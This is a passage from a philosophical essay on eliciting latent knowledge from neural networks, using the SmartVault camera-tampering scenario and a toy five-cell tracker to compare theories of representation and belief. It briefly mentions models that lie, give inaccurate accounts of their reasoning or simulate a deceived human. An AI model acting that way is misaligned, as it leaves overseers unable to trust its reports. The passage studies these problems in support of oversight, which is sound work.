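Gładziejewski and Miłkowski argue that the similarity between the rat's brain and the maze is a cause of the rat's success. They are answering the objection that the brain's structure must be the cause, since the experiment changes only the brain. They reply that a change to the brain alters what the rat does, but its success also depends on the maze. If the experimenters rebuilt the maze to fit the distorted map, the rat would behave differently and still find the food. The same change in the brain can therefore raise, lower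 or preserve the rat's success, and only the degree of similarity predicts which. They add that similarity helps only up to a point, because a map with every detail would take too long to use.

### Two conditions on exploitation

Williams divides the claim that a system exploits a correspondence into two conditions. *Causal sensitivity* requires that later processing respond to the relation $R$ between the vehicles, not just to each vehicle separately. *Success relevance* requires that the system's success depend on how well $R$ matches the relation $R^*$ in the target. The rat would meet the first condition if some process in its brain responded to the length of a firing sequence, and the second if it found food more easily when shorter sequences stood for shorter routes.

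These conditions answer the objection that correspondences are too easy to find, which is true of bare correspondences. Given any pairing $f$ of five internal states with five cells of a room, one can define $R$ to hold between two states exactly when $R^*$ holds between their cells, which guarantees a perfect match. But usually nothing in the network responds to a relation defined this way, so it fails the test of causal sensitivity. Other correspondences fail the test of success relevance. Williams imagines that distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy. The frog's brain may well respond to the distances between its own activity patterns, but the asteroids have no bearing on whether the frog catches flies. Correspondences that pass both tests are rare, and a network that has one has usually acquired it through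 training.

Williams uses an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick to illustrate causal sensitivity in a language model. They found that some models answer questions about capital cities partly by adding a particular list of numbers to an activation. They took the list that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" and added it in other prompts, where it turned "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu". The addition had no effect in 37 percent of cases, and in many others it made the right city more likely without changing the answer. So the step from country to capital seems to be roughly the same throughout part of the activation space, and the models use it. Williams also suggests, more speculatively, that a model works out the step by comparing "France" with "Paris" earlier in the prompt, which would be a clearer case of sensitivity to a relation.

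A network's design affects which relations it can use. Mallory argues in *Formats of representation in large language models* that structural representation requires operations that act on relations between vehicles. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, have such operations in their attention heads, which compare the activations for different words by multiplying them together. Mallory contrasts transformers with older recurrent networks, which compress all their input into one activation and have no operation for comparing the parts.

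Artiga takes up a test that Shea and others proposed. If a closer match between $R$ and $R^*$ makes success more likely, and a looser one makes it less likely, that is evidence that the system exploits the correspondence. The cricket's bat detector fails this test, because doubling the ratio between the cell's two firing rates with an injection wouldn't affect the cricket's escapes as long as the cell still switched on for bats. Even a spatial layout in the brain can fail. In the primary visual cortex, neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring points in the visual field, and one explanation is that short connections save energy. If that is the whole explanation, moving some cells while preserving their connections wouldn't worsen the animal's sight.

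How much the test demands depends on what counts as using a relation. Artiga's least demanding example is a bee that links yellow with nectar, which helps it because yellow flowers have a lasting connection with nectar. If a child painted all the flowers in a garden pink, the local bees would learn to link pink with nectar and would do badly once the paint was gone. The bee's success depends on the relation between its two internal states, but nothing in the bee has to measure that relation. Shea requires a component that measures it. One candidate is a proposed mechanism for tracking which features belong to the same object, in which neurons for "yellow" and "round" fire in step when a single object is both, and other neurons respond to the timing. Stricter readings also require that the system perform varied operations on the representing states, or use them when what they represent is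 absent.

For a network to have latent knowledge, it seems enough that its predictions go wrong whenever the relations among its internal states are wrong. Those relations then affect what the network predicts, whether or not another component measures them. However, this weaker requirement also counts very simple mechanisms as structural representations.

### A diamond on five cells

A small example shows what the conditions require of a network. A diamond starts in the middle of a row of five cells, numbered 1 to 5. At each step, an action moves it one cell left, moves it one cell right or leaves it in place, and a move into the wall at either end has no effect. The network takes four actions as input and predicts the last frame of the video, which shows the diamond in its final cell. Of the $3^4 = 81$ possible sequences, 19 end with the diamond in cell 3, 17 each in cells 2 and 4, and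 14 each in cells 1 and 5. The network is trained on 60 sequences chosen at random, and the other 21 are held out.

Two different networks could forecast all 60 correctly. The *tracker* has five units, exactly one of which is on at any time, so it has five states, $s_1$ to $s_5$. It starts in $s_3$. The action "right" moves it from $s_1$ to $s_2$, from $s_2$ to $s_3$ and so on, and "left" moves it back. The last layer turns $s_i$ into a picture of the diamond in cell $i$. The *look-up network* has 60 units, one for each training sequence. Once all four actions have come in, the unit for that sequence switches on, and the last layer produces the picture stored for it.

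A linear probe can read the diamond's final cell from either network. From the look-up network, however, it can read anything at all. Write the code for training sequence $k$ as $c_k$, a list of 60 numbers with a 1 in place $k$ and 0 everywhere else. Let $y_1, \dots, y_{60}$ be any labels whatever, and use them as the probe's weights:

$$w = (y_1, y_2, \dots, y_{60}), \qquad w \cdot c_k = y_k \ \text{ for every } k.$$

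A probe on the look-up network fits the labels perfectly whether they are the diamond's cell after two steps or the results of 60 coin flips. A probe on the tracker's final state has much less freedom, because all sequences that end in the same cell leave the tracker in the same state. There are $2^{60}$ ways to label the training sequences "yes" or "no". A probe on the look-up network can fit all of them, while a probe on the tracker can fit only $2^5$, or 32.

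A careful researcher would notice the difference by training the probe on 50 of the codes and testing it on the other ten. The probe would have learned nothing about those ten, but this shows only that the codes share no pattern. By the standard of used information, the look-up network still knows where the diamond ends up in each of the 60 sequences, since each code carries that information and lowers the loss. Structuralists deny that the network has a map, because nothing in it depends on how one code relates to another.

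The 21 held-out sequences are the obvious test. The tracker gets them all right because it has learned each of the steps in them. The look-up network has no codes for these sequences, and if it always output the middle cell, it would get about five right.

Success on new sequences isn't conclusive, though. A network could be a *counter*, which keeps a running total of right moves minus left moves, adds it to 3 at the end, and replaces any result beyond a wall with the nearest cell. This gives the correct answer for 79 of the 81 sequences. It fails only for "right, right, right, left" and its mirror image, where the wall blocks the diamond's third move before it turns back. In more than half of all random splits, both exceptions fall among the 60 training sequences. The network could then memorise them and forecast all 21 new sequences correctly, even though its running total can stand for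 a nonexistent cell beyond the wall.

An intervention can distinguish the counter from the tracker. Researchers let each network read two actions, shift its position code one cell to the right, and let it continue. For "left, stay, right, right", the tracker would normally end in $s_4$. The shift moves it from $s_2$ to $s_3$ after the second action, so it forecasts cell 5, as does the counter. The networks differ on "right, stay, right, left". The shift puts the tracker in $s_5$, where the next "right" has no effect and "left" returns it to $s_4$, so it still forecasts cell 4. The shift raises the counter's total from 1 to 2, and the remaining actions take it to 3 and back to 2, so it forecasts cell 5. The tracker's states therefore behave like places in a row with a wall at the end, even when researchers have altered its position code. The look-up network has no position code to shift halfway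 through. Researchers could swap one finished code for another, but no single change would move all its forecasts by one cell.

The last test scrambles the order of the cells. Researchers change which state each action leads to, but keep the tracker's starting state and the picture that goes with each state. In the intact network, all four steps to the right match the room, and all 81 forecasts are correct. When the states are reordered as $s_2, s_1, s_3, s_4, s_5$, two of the four steps still match, and 50 forecasts are correct. In the order $s_4, s_1, s_3, s_5, s_2$, no steps match, and the only correct forecasts are the 19 for sequences that end where they began. Success falls with the degree of correspondence, as structuralists predict. The errors are predictable too. Under the second scramble, whenever the diamond is in cell 4, the picture shows it in cell 5.

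The look-up network has no links between codes to scramble. As with the scrambled shapes of the thermostat's strip, researchers could make any two codes more or less alike without changing a forecast, as long as each sequence still produced its own code and each code still produced its own picture.

Even the tracker may not satisfy Shea's stricter reading of structural representation, because it moves between its states without comparing them. A search procedure would add this comparison if it ran the tracker on many plans and chose the one that reached a given cell in the fewest steps. The rat makes a similar comparison if it picks the shortest firing sequence.

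### Hidden places and new plans

A basic difficulty in eliciting latent knowledge is that people can't label what they can't see, and structure could help with this. Suppose a pillar hides cell 4 from the camera. In 17 of the 81 sequences, the last frame shows no diamond, and a person who has only that frame can't tell whether the diamond is behind the pillar or gone. The tracker still needs a state for the hidden cell, because the next action may bring the diamond out on either side.

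Researchers could work out what this state stands for without any labelled examples of it. They would use the pictures to match the other four states to cells, then see that "right" leads from $s_3$ to the unknown state and from there to $s_5$, which fits only cell 4. If another state also produced an empty picture, but no action led from it back to a visible diamond, it would be a better candidate for "the thief has it". A probe trained in the ordinary way needs labels for the hidden cases, or at least some reason to think that what it learned from visible cases carries over to them.

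The method has limits even in this small world. If a thief could put the diamond in either of two pockets, and none of the network's predictions depended on which one, we could not distinguish the two states by relations alone. Correlation is also still useful, because the pictures identify the visible cells, which give the rest of the map its meaning.

A network also benefits from a map because it can run the map on cases it has never met. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski compare two people crossing a city. One has made the trip many times and reacts to landmarks, turning left at the church and right at the second crossing. The other has never been there and follows satellite navigation, so what she does depends on the map stored in the device. The navigation system can also plan a trip for next year or one that nobody will ever take, and no one could be reacting to such a trip because it hasn't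 happened. Millière and Buckner note that cognitive scientists often require a world model to let a system simulate possible futures, infer hidden causes and consider what would have happened otherwise.

The SmartVault's predictor similarly has to forecast plans that nobody has carried out, and the dangerous ones are likely to resemble no training example. A look-up network may contain and use information about every familiar robbery but have none about a new one. If the predictor correctly forecasts the footage of a new plan by following the diamond through a map of the room, researchers have an internal state to look for, even though no person could have labelled that plan. But the predictor could also have used a shortcut, like the counter's, that predicts the footage correctly but not what happens in the room.

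### When the camera replays old footage

In a version of the five-cell example without the pillar, the camera starts replaying old footage after the second action, and the network receives a signal that the replay has begun. The footage shows the diamond in the middle cell. The last two actions still move the diamond, but the correct forecast is now a picture of the diamond in the middle cell whatever those actions are, so the diamond's actual position no longer affects the loss.

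A tracker could handle the replay in two ways. It could keep updating its state with each action while its last layer ignored the state and drew the middle cell, or it could stop updating its state when the replay began. The forecasts would be identical. To find out which it did, researchers could erase the replay signal just before the last layer and look at the picture. Suppose the diamond was in cell 4 when the replay started, and two more actions followed. There are nine possible pairs of actions. A tracker that kept updating would draw the diamond in its real cell for all nine. One that stopped would always draw cell 4, which is right for only three: "stay, stay", "left, right" and "right, left".

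On either view, the tracker that stopped doesn't know where the diamond is now. It is harder to say whether the one that kept going still knows, because its state matches the diamond's real location perfectly but has no effect on what it forecasts.

Under the used-information view, the answer depends on which alternative one imagines. The fifth of the seven criteria requires that the same outputs would have had a very different loss if the facts had been different. If the replay continues and only the diamond moves, the footage and the loss stay the same, so the criterion isn't met. If the replay had never started, the footage would have shown the real cell, and the information in the tracker's state would have lowered the loss. The same is true if the replay had lasted one step before the camera returned to the room. The criterion doesn't specify which comparison to make. And since Christiano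 and colleagues didn't intend their criteria as necessary conditions, failing this one wouldn't show that the network is ignorant.

Structuralists face the same difficulty if success has to depend on the correspondence on every occasion, because someone could scramble all five states during the replay without making any forecast wrong. But structuralists can appeal to the mechanism's history, which for a trained network is its training. Williams adopts Shea's idea that what counts as success for a system depends on the outcomes that stabilised its behaviour. The tracker acquired its links from state to state because wrong links led to wrong pictures whenever the camera was live. On this account, the links acquired the function of following the diamond, and they still perform it during the replay, just as a rat's place cells still stand for places while the rat is asleep. The account therefore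 implies that the tracker that kept going knows where the diamond is.

Defenders of the used-information view can also appeal to training, if they require only that the information helped during training. The two views then agree about the tracker, but they still disagree about a look-up network whose code for a familiar sequence stays active during the replay. The code carries information about the diamond's real cell, and that information helped in training, but the network has no map.

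The appeal to history is open to doubt because training rewarded the tracker for correct pictures. In live footage, the diamond's place in the room and its place on the screen always change together. Williams describes a frog that snaps at small black flying things, and argues that its task is to catch flies because catching flies stabilised the habit. By the same reasoning, a critic could hold that the tracker's task was only to produce correct pictures. Experiments like the one with the erased signal show that the state kept following the actions after the screen had stopped doing so. This counts against the critic's view but doesn't settle what the state's function is.

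The training data also affect whether a predictor learns to keep track of the diamond while the camera shows replayed footage. If every replay in training lasts until the end of the sequence, a predictor that stops updating the diamond's position during the replay has no higher loss as a result. If some replays end earlier, that predictor has to forecast the live picture from an outdated position, which raises its loss. Developers who want a predictor to track the diamond during replays therefore have a reason to include some replays that end before the sequence does.

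A map alone does not distinguish a place the network is merely considering from the place where it takes the diamond to be, so some further feature must make that distinction. When the search procedure tries out a plan that nobody will carry out, the tracker passes through the same states as it would for a real one. It may end in $s_5$, which stands for cell 5, and the network has made no mistake even if the diamond never leaves the middle.

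## Knowledge as a state that works like a belief

Suppose a language model is writing a story about the SmartVault in which a thief swaps the diamond for a glass copy while the guard sleeps. The guard wakes up, glances at the pedestal and phones the owner to say that the diamond is safe. To write this well, the model has to keep track of two locations for the diamond, because the thief has it in her bag while the guard thinks it is still on the pedestal, and each acts accordingly. A researcher might find a map for each location in the model's activations and show that the model uses both. Neither map would show where the model itself takes the diamond to be. The model presumably doesn't take there to be a diamond at all, since the story is fiction.

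The belief view of latent knowledge therefore requires more than a map. On this view, a network knows that the diamond is gone only if it has a state that has that content and functions as a belief.

The main argument for this view starts from the idea that an honest speaker reports what she takes to be true, not whatever is on her mind. If a reporter read out the active map, it would report a theft every time the network modelled a possible one. When the network was modelling the guard, the reporter would repeat the guard's mistake, and so give the same answers as a human simulator even though it was reading the predictor's own states. Defenders of the view conclude that only a belief-like state can be the subject of an honest report.

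### Contents and attitudes

Philosophers call belief, desire, intention and supposition propositional attitudes. Each is an attitude towards a proposition, which is called its content. One person can believe that it is hot outside while another only wants it to be true. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers who study a network's internals should look for attitudes as well as contents. An AI system that believes a war has begun is very different from one that has a war as its goal, although the belief and the goal have the same content.

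Much current work identifies representations of something less than a whole proposition. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz 2025) describes a feature in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, both in pictures and in several languages. When researchers amplified it, the model answered a question about the highest-calorie food at McDonald's with "The Golden Gate Bridge itself". The feature represents the bridge and strongly affects behaviour, but we can't tell from either what the model takes to be true of the bridge.

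Chalmers proposes a *thought log*, a running list of a system's attitudes. In his chess example, the log records the goal of winning, a judgement with credence (degree of belief) 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. A log for the SmartVault might record that the predictor supposes the system carries out a plan and predicts that, if so, the diamond will be gone but the owner will think it is safe. A reporter that ignored attitudes could present the owner's mistaken belief as the predictor's forecast.

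No existing method produces a full log of this kind. Researchers can train probes to read some propositions, such as where each piece is on a game board, because they have labels for which ones are true. They have no comparable labels for what a network aims at or merely supposes. A model's written reasoning contains goals and probabilities in plain sentences, but it is often an inaccurate account of how the model reached its answer.

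Attitudes in this broad sense don't require a mind. Chalmers thinks even a thermostat can represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and have the goal that it be 70. Both states are about temperature, but one is a reading and the other a goal because the furnace runs until the reading matches the goal. If playing such roles is enough for states to count as attitudes, researchers can look for attitudes in a predictor by examining what its states do, without first having a theory of consciousness.

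### World models that are not beliefs

Storing information, as a tree's rings do, is not enough to make a state a belief. *Are language models rational?* argues that representing the world is not enough either.

The argument starts from the claim that truth is the standard of correctness for belief but not for imagining. If someone falsely believes that he is the head chef of a French restaurant, his belief is defective, even if it gives him confidence in the kitchen. Imagining the same thing isn't defective just because it is false.

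In a language model trained only to predict text, the internal states are there to help it predict, so a state is defective if it makes the predictions worse. The network may build a world model to do this, but a simpler, false picture of the world would not be defective if it predicted the text better. The paper concludes that even an accurate world model in such a network doesn't consist of beliefs.

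By the same reasoning, a SmartVault predictor trained only to forecast footage has no beliefs about the room. Its internal map may track the diamond into the thief's bag, but the map is correct in the relevant sense if it leads to accurate predictions of the footage.

The paper allows that other training can make truth part of what a model's states are for, such as when raters reward truthful answers, developers select the training text for its truth, or a camera connects the model to its surroundings. But it notes that raters reward what *they* believe to be true, and that a camera may connect a model only to how things look. In the SmartVault, the thief deceives both the raters and the camera, so neither would clearly give the predictor's states the aim of being true of the room.

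The argument seems too strict. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that natural selection favoured reproduction, not truth, yet people track the truth in some matters as a by-product. They are answering the claim that a text predictor can't track truth at all, but the comparison also bears on standards of correctness. If a human belief can be defective because it is false, even though tracking truth was only a means to reproduction, it is unclear why a network's internal state can't be defective for the same reason when tracking truth is only a means to prediction.

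*Are language models rational?* also gives a way to measure how strongly a model believes a proposition $p$, if it has beliefs. Ask the model whether $p$ is the case. Let $as(p)$ be the total probability it gives to answers that assent, such as "yes" and "indeed", and $ds(p)$ the total for answers that dissent. Its credence is then

$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}.$$

If the model assigns probability 0.6 to assent, 0.2 to dissent and the remaining 0.2 to evasions, its credence is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. The paper restricts this measure to beliefs revealed in the model's answers. Lying is asserting something contrary to what one believes, so the measure would assign a model that has learned to lie a high credence in its own lies. Detecting those lies requires a way to identify the model's beliefs that doesn't start from its answers.

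### Four standards

Herrmann and Levinstein look for beliefs inside the network, meaning internal states that mark claims as true or false, or as more or less likely, and that the model uses to choose its output. They set four standards for these states, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

To count as accurate, the state should usually be right about matters on which the model ought to have true beliefs. Otherwise it could hardly help explain why the model performs so well. Researchers can test accuracy with settled facts, but there truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online. A probe can learn one of these properties instead of truth. Some truth probes that did well on plain statements failed when the test included negations.

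Coherence concerns how the state treats related claims. If it gives 0.95 to "Paris is in France", it should give about 0.05 to "Paris is not in France". It should give the same value to "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", and its values for claims joined by "and" or "or" should be consistent with its values for the separate claims. Coherence can be tested without knowing which claims are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the values for "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. Coherence is a weak standard by itself, because the claims that hold in a consistent novel are also coherent.

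A state is uniform if researchers can read it with the same method for every subject. To test this, they could fit a probe on claims about cities and apply it, unchanged, to claims about numbers. If high values meant "true" for cities and "false" for numbers, the state would not be uniform. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement and grant that a model might track truth piecemeal. Uniformity matters a great deal for eliciting latent knowledge, because people fit a reporter on cases they can check and then rely on it in cases they can't.

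Researchers can test whether a model uses a state the way one uses a belief by changing that state and observing what the model does. In one example, a person going out in the rain asks the model whether to bring an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Researchers shift the model's state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was using that state as one uses a belief, to work out what to do. In general this is hard to test, because the effect of a belief depends on the rest of the system. For example, more true beliefs would help both an honest model and a deceptive one, but the two models would produce very different outputs.

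A state can meet three of these standards and fail the fourth. Suppose a middle layer of a model computes a number for every sentence, close to 1 if the sentence is true and close to 0 if it is false. When a sentence's number is close to 1, its negation's is close to 0, and the same probe can read the number for every subject. But no later layer uses the number, and the model computes its answers separately, so changing the number never changes the answers. The state is accurate, coherent and uniform, but it is not one of the model's beliefs because the model doesn't use it.

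The model's state for what a story's narrator accepts is a more awkward example. If the narrator is consistently deluded, the state can be coherent, cover every subject and shape every line of the story, and fail only the accuracy test. When the narrator is well informed instead, the same state passes all four tests, although it still represents the narrator's opinions. This doesn't refute Herrmann and Levinstein, who offer standards rather than a definition, but it means researchers should run the tests on prompts in which the speaker is wrong.

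Accuracy and use correspond closely to Harding's conditions of information and use. Coherence and uniformity have no counterpart in her account, which is about linguistic properties such as grammatical number. A state that represents a single fact, such as that a camera has been tampered with, could therefore meet her conditions and still be too isolated to count as a belief.

### Tacit knowledge

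Tacit knowledge, as the philosopher Martin Davies uses the term, lies between isolated information and full belief. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule if it contains no explicit statement of the rule but a single internal mechanism produces all the behaviour the rule describes. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) applies this idea to facts. A network might complete many different sentences about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris" because it has memorised each sentence separately, or because all the completions depend on one internal structure, a *causal common factor*. Changing the common factor would affect every completion, rather than only one as with a memorised sentence.

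Davies sets two further conditions. The system's inputs and outputs must have meanings, and inputs about the same thing must share some property that makes the system process them by the same route. He thought neural networks would fail the second condition, because they encode "coffee" differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that language models place similar meanings close together in activation space, and that this closeness can play the same role as an identical shared property.

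Her main evidence is an experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues, who edited a middle layer of a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in another city. After an edit that put the tower in Berlin, the model also mentioned passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way there. The change carried over to paraphrases and mostly left other facts unchanged, as one would expect of a common factor. Budding regards the evidence as preliminary, partly because later work found that edits elsewhere in the network were about as effective.

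Tacit knowledge may still not be belief. Gareth Evans argued that a belief can be used for many purposes, whereas a tacit state serves only one. A speaker's tacit grammar helps her form sentences, but she can't use it to plan her day, and she may lack the concepts to state it. The edited fact about the tower seems to fall between the two. Chalmers notes that a model edited to put the tower in Rome may produce advice to fly there to see it, but doesn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with the tower's name.

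The SmartVault's owner has no reason to insist on Evans's stricter standard for belief. Suppose a common factor makes the predictor repeat the old picture after every kind of tampering and has no other effect. By that standard, the factor isn't a belief that someone has tampered with the camera, but the owner would still want to know about it.

### Maps with sentence-like content

A map contains no sentences, so it can't contain the sentence "The diamond is gone." Chalmers deals with this problem by extending the notion of an attitude to map-like states. A mouse's map of its surroundings can be right or wrong, and one can describe its content as the set of possible situations in which it would be right. The five-cell tracker's state $s_4$ is right in every situation where the diamond is in cell 4. If the tracker had another state for the thief's bag, that state would be right only in situations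 where the diamond was in none of the five cells, so anyone who could read the map could conclude from that state that the diamond was gone.

Not knowing where the diamond went is harder to represent. The tracker has exactly one state on at a time, so it always represents the diamond as being in one particular place. A network could represent uncertainty by spreading weight over several states. With 0.02 on each of the five cells and 0.3 on each of three hiding places outside the vault, its credence that the diamond is gone would be $3 \times 0.3 = 0.9$. These weights would also meet the standard of coherence, since the credences in "gone" and "not gone" add up to 1. Structuralists can therefore account for the content, and for much of the coherence, without positing sentences inside the network.

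The map still doesn't determine the attitude, since $s_5$ can also be on for a plan the network is only considering. The attitude depends on what turned the state on and what the network does with it.

The SmartVault's predictor forecasts the results of *possible* sequences of actions, so each forecast is conditional on those actions being carried out. At most, it could believe that the diamond will be gone if the system carries out a dangerous plan. The owner needs to know this before approving the plan. A belief view that counted only the unconditional belief that the diamond is gone would miss it.

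### Beliefs shown in action

If attitudes depend on what a state does, perhaps a system can have them because of how it acts. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein take belief to require both internal representations and dispositions to act. They cite Robert Stalnaker's definition, on which believing $P$ means being disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if $P$ and one's other beliefs were true. On this definition, the thief in the story counts as believing that her bag contains the diamond because she wants money and takes the bag to a dealer, which would get her money if the diamond were in it.

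Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet the main philosophical conditions for representation, including structural ones, but they leave open whether the models have beliefs. Their most serious doubt is that small changes to a prompt can change a model's behaviour, which may therefore be too unstable to show what the model believes. One reply is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs. Another is that the beliefs are stable but the model sometimes says something other than what it believes. As evidence that models do have beliefs, they cite coding agents, which break a goal into steps, test their work and change the plan when it fails.

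Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether behaviour is steady enough. They gave models cases with a yes-or-no unknown, such as whether a patient has chronic kidney disease or whether a certain player is the werewolf in a game of Werewolf. For each of 500 cases in each of three domains, they used 16 prompts. Some asked for a probability, and others asked for a decision or offered a bet. They then tried to explain all 16 responses with a single number $z$ between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief. For decisions with a stated threshold $\tau$, the probability of acting is given by

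$$\operatorname{logit} \Pr(\text{act} \mid z) = \alpha + \beta\,[\operatorname{logit}(z) - \operatorname{logit}(\tau)], \qquad \operatorname{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}.$$

A bet that pays two to one is worth taking if the chance of winning is above 1/3. For a model with $z = 0.6$ and $\alpha = 0$, the formula gives a 75 percent chance of accepting when $\beta = 1$ and about 99 percent when $\beta = 4$. With a higher $\beta$, the model's choices follow its belief more closely.

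In the most capable models, a value of $z$ inferred from stated probabilities predicted the decisions well, and the reverse also worked. The predictions ranked responses correctly 80 to 95 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. Allowing two numbers per case instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. Weaker models were much noisier. These results are good evidence that capable models act on something that works like a degree of belief, at least in decisions of this kind, and they weaken the objection from unstable prompts.

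Smolin and Wilder's approach is much less help with beliefs that a model's behaviour hides, because they infer $z$ from outputs. If a model consistently answered and bet as a deceived owner would, the formula would fit just as well, with the owner's degree of belief as $z$.

The SmartVault is also a hard case for Stalnaker's definition, because the system's actions give it beliefs about the wrong thing. The predictor only makes forecasts, but the system as a whole acts by picking plans whose footage raters would like. Those choices make sense if the footage will look as forecast, wherever the diamond is. Judged by its actions, then, the system has beliefs about the footage and none about the diamond, even if a map in the predictor follows the diamond out of the building.

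### A character who is wrong

When a model writes the guard's lines, the belief view needs a way to distinguish the guard's mistake from one of the model's own. One obvious test is how widely the model uses the state. The guard's belief about the vault should affect what the guard says and does, but not how the model answers questions outside the story.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) ran a test of this kind in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, using 15 characters from the past, ten of them real people. They compared claims the character would have accepted, such as Darwin's belief that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves, with false claims on the same topics that the character would have rejected. They also used a truth probe, scaled so that the average falsehood scores 0 and the average truth scores 1.

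After training on 300 answers in character, Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as the character 98 percent of the time, but the probe's score for the character's false beliefs rose by only 0.05. Sturgeon and colleagues then had the model assert such a belief and replied that many experts disagreed. It stood by the claim 14 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for true claims that the character would also have accepted. When a later question depended on the false belief, the model reasoned from it in about a third of cases. It often took the claim back while still speaking as the character, so it hadn't just dropped the role.

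This is roughly what the belief view predicts for a state that the model uses only to write a character's lines. The probe results support the view less strongly than the behaviour does, because the characters' errors are plausible claims and the probe may respond partly to plausibility. After training, these errors scored 0.43, far above an ordinary falsehood. A claim's score predicted only modestly whether the model would defend it, with a correlation of 0.21.

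Deeper training made the character's beliefs harder to distinguish from the model's own. Open Character Training first trains a model towards a written description of the character and then on the character's reflections about itself. The Llama model trained this way defended the character's false beliefs 62 percent of the time and reasoned from them 70 percent of the time. It also denied modern truths far more often than the original model did. Judged by how widely the model used them, these beliefs had begun to become its own. The direction that separated true from false in its activations had also rotated. A probe fitted before the training still detected the character's false beliefs moving towards "true", but it missed modern truths moving towards "false".

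## Doubts about the notion, and ways to do without it

The used-information, structural and belief views all assume that a state inside a network can stand for something outside it, such as the diamond's location. Some philosophers think that describing states this way adds nothing once we know how the mechanism works. *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge* (Facchin, 2021) argues that this is true even of map-like states.

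### A smoke detector with a memory

The challenge in Facchin's title comes from William Ramsey. Anyone who claims that a brain or machine contains representations has to show that they function as representations, as a map does for a traveller. Ramsey thought simple detectors don't function that way. Facchin gives the example of a gun's firing pin, which touches the bullet only when someone has pulled the trigger. Gunsmiths include the pin for that reason, so the gun relies on information that the pin's position carries. But the pin only passes a push along, and nobody thinks it represents the trigger.

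Facchin then takes the most demanding definition of structural representation he knows, Gładziejewski's, which has four conditions. The state must resemble its target in structure, the system must use the resemblance to guide its actions, the state must be able to work while cut off from the target, and the system must be able to detect the state's errors. For example, a street map meets all four conditions when a traveller uses it.

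Facchin argues that some detectors also meet the conditions for structural representation. The usual reply is that a thermostat would work just as well if the shapes its strip takes at different temperatures were scrambled, so it doesn't use any resemblance between the shapes and the temperatures. Facchin answers that the thermostat does use the order in which the shapes occur. If the room goes from 17 to 18 to 19 degrees while the strip takes its shapes for 17, 19 and 18, the furnace gets the wrong signal twice. For the last two conditions, Facchin turns to robots. A touch sensor in one robot's network kept feeding its own noisy output back to itself, which made the robot turn on the spot to look for a target it couldn't sense. Another robot compared the input it expected with the input it received, and ran its motors only while the two differed.

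Facchin combines the four conditions in an imaginary smoke detector. It is mounted on the ceiling of a building where fires also produce heavy fumes, which linger near the floor where the detector can't sense them. An engineer adds a capacitor, which stores energy while the fire burns and then releases it slowly. A longer fire leaves more fumes and more stored energy, so the alarm keeps ringing until the fumes have cleared. If a heat sensor doesn't confirm the fire in time, a timer cuts off the alarm, which lets the device correct its own errors. The capacitor now meets all four conditions, but Facchin points out that it is still just a battery for the alarm. The timer didn't change what the capacitor does, so it is hard to see how adding the timer could have turned the capacitor into a representation.

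Artiga replies that simple detectors exploit a correspondence only in the loosest sense, which requires only that each state occur at the right time. This seems to answer the argument from timing. If each of the strip's states matches the current temperature, their order in time is already fixed, so it adds nothing to the separate matches. The room also determines that order, whereas in the five-cell tracker, links inside the network determine which state comes next. Changing one of those links can spoil the forecasts for many different sequences.

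The capacitor is harder to dismiss, because it keeps running by itself and has to run down at the same rate as the fumes clear. Lee and Calder (2023), in *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)*, consider several replies. One could add a fifth condition, though they admit that nobody has proposed a good one. One could also say that maps and detectors differ only in degree, a view the example of the springs supports, or accept that a few elaborate detectors are representations without accepting that all detectors are.

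The last two replies are compatible, and both seem right. The capacitor models a single quantity as it discharges, and someone could measure its charge to learn how much of the fumes remained. The SmartVault's owner would be glad to have such a component in the predictor, regardless of what philosophers called it.

Artiga doubts that correspondence is what makes a rat's map a clear case of representation. If simple devices also exploit correspondences in some sense, the reason may instead be that the rat can use its map to plan routes it isn't currently taking. He also notes that people who find structural correspondences in neural networks still have to show that weakening the match makes the networks do worse. Passing this test wouldn't satisfy Facchin, who observes that a gun also becomes less reliable when its pin's position matches the trigger's less well. But it would show what the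 network's forecasts depend on, which matters more to the owner than whether the network's states count as representations.

### Knowledge that never shows

Other philosophers deny that beliefs are internal states. On the dispositional view associated with Gilbert Ryle, to believe that the ice is thin is to be disposed to skate warily, warn others, and so on. Interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett hold that a system has a belief if we can best predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with that belief. Like Stalnaker's definition, both views make latent knowledge hard to describe, because the predictor's only behaviour is to forecast footage.

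A dispositionalist can reply that something can have a disposition without ever showing it. A glass that is always wrapped in foam is still fragile. Similarly, the tracker that kept updating during the replay would have drawn the diamond in its real cell if researchers had erased the replay signal. Some latent knowledge therefore consists in what a network would do under other conditions.

It is hard to say which conditions count. If they include any intervention at all, the requirement is too weak, because even a tree meets it: cutting it down reveals its age. If they include only ordinary inputs, the view can't distinguish two networks that always give the same outputs. A look-up network with a code for each of the 81 sequences in the five-cell world would make the same forecasts as the tracker, so on this view it would have the same beliefs.

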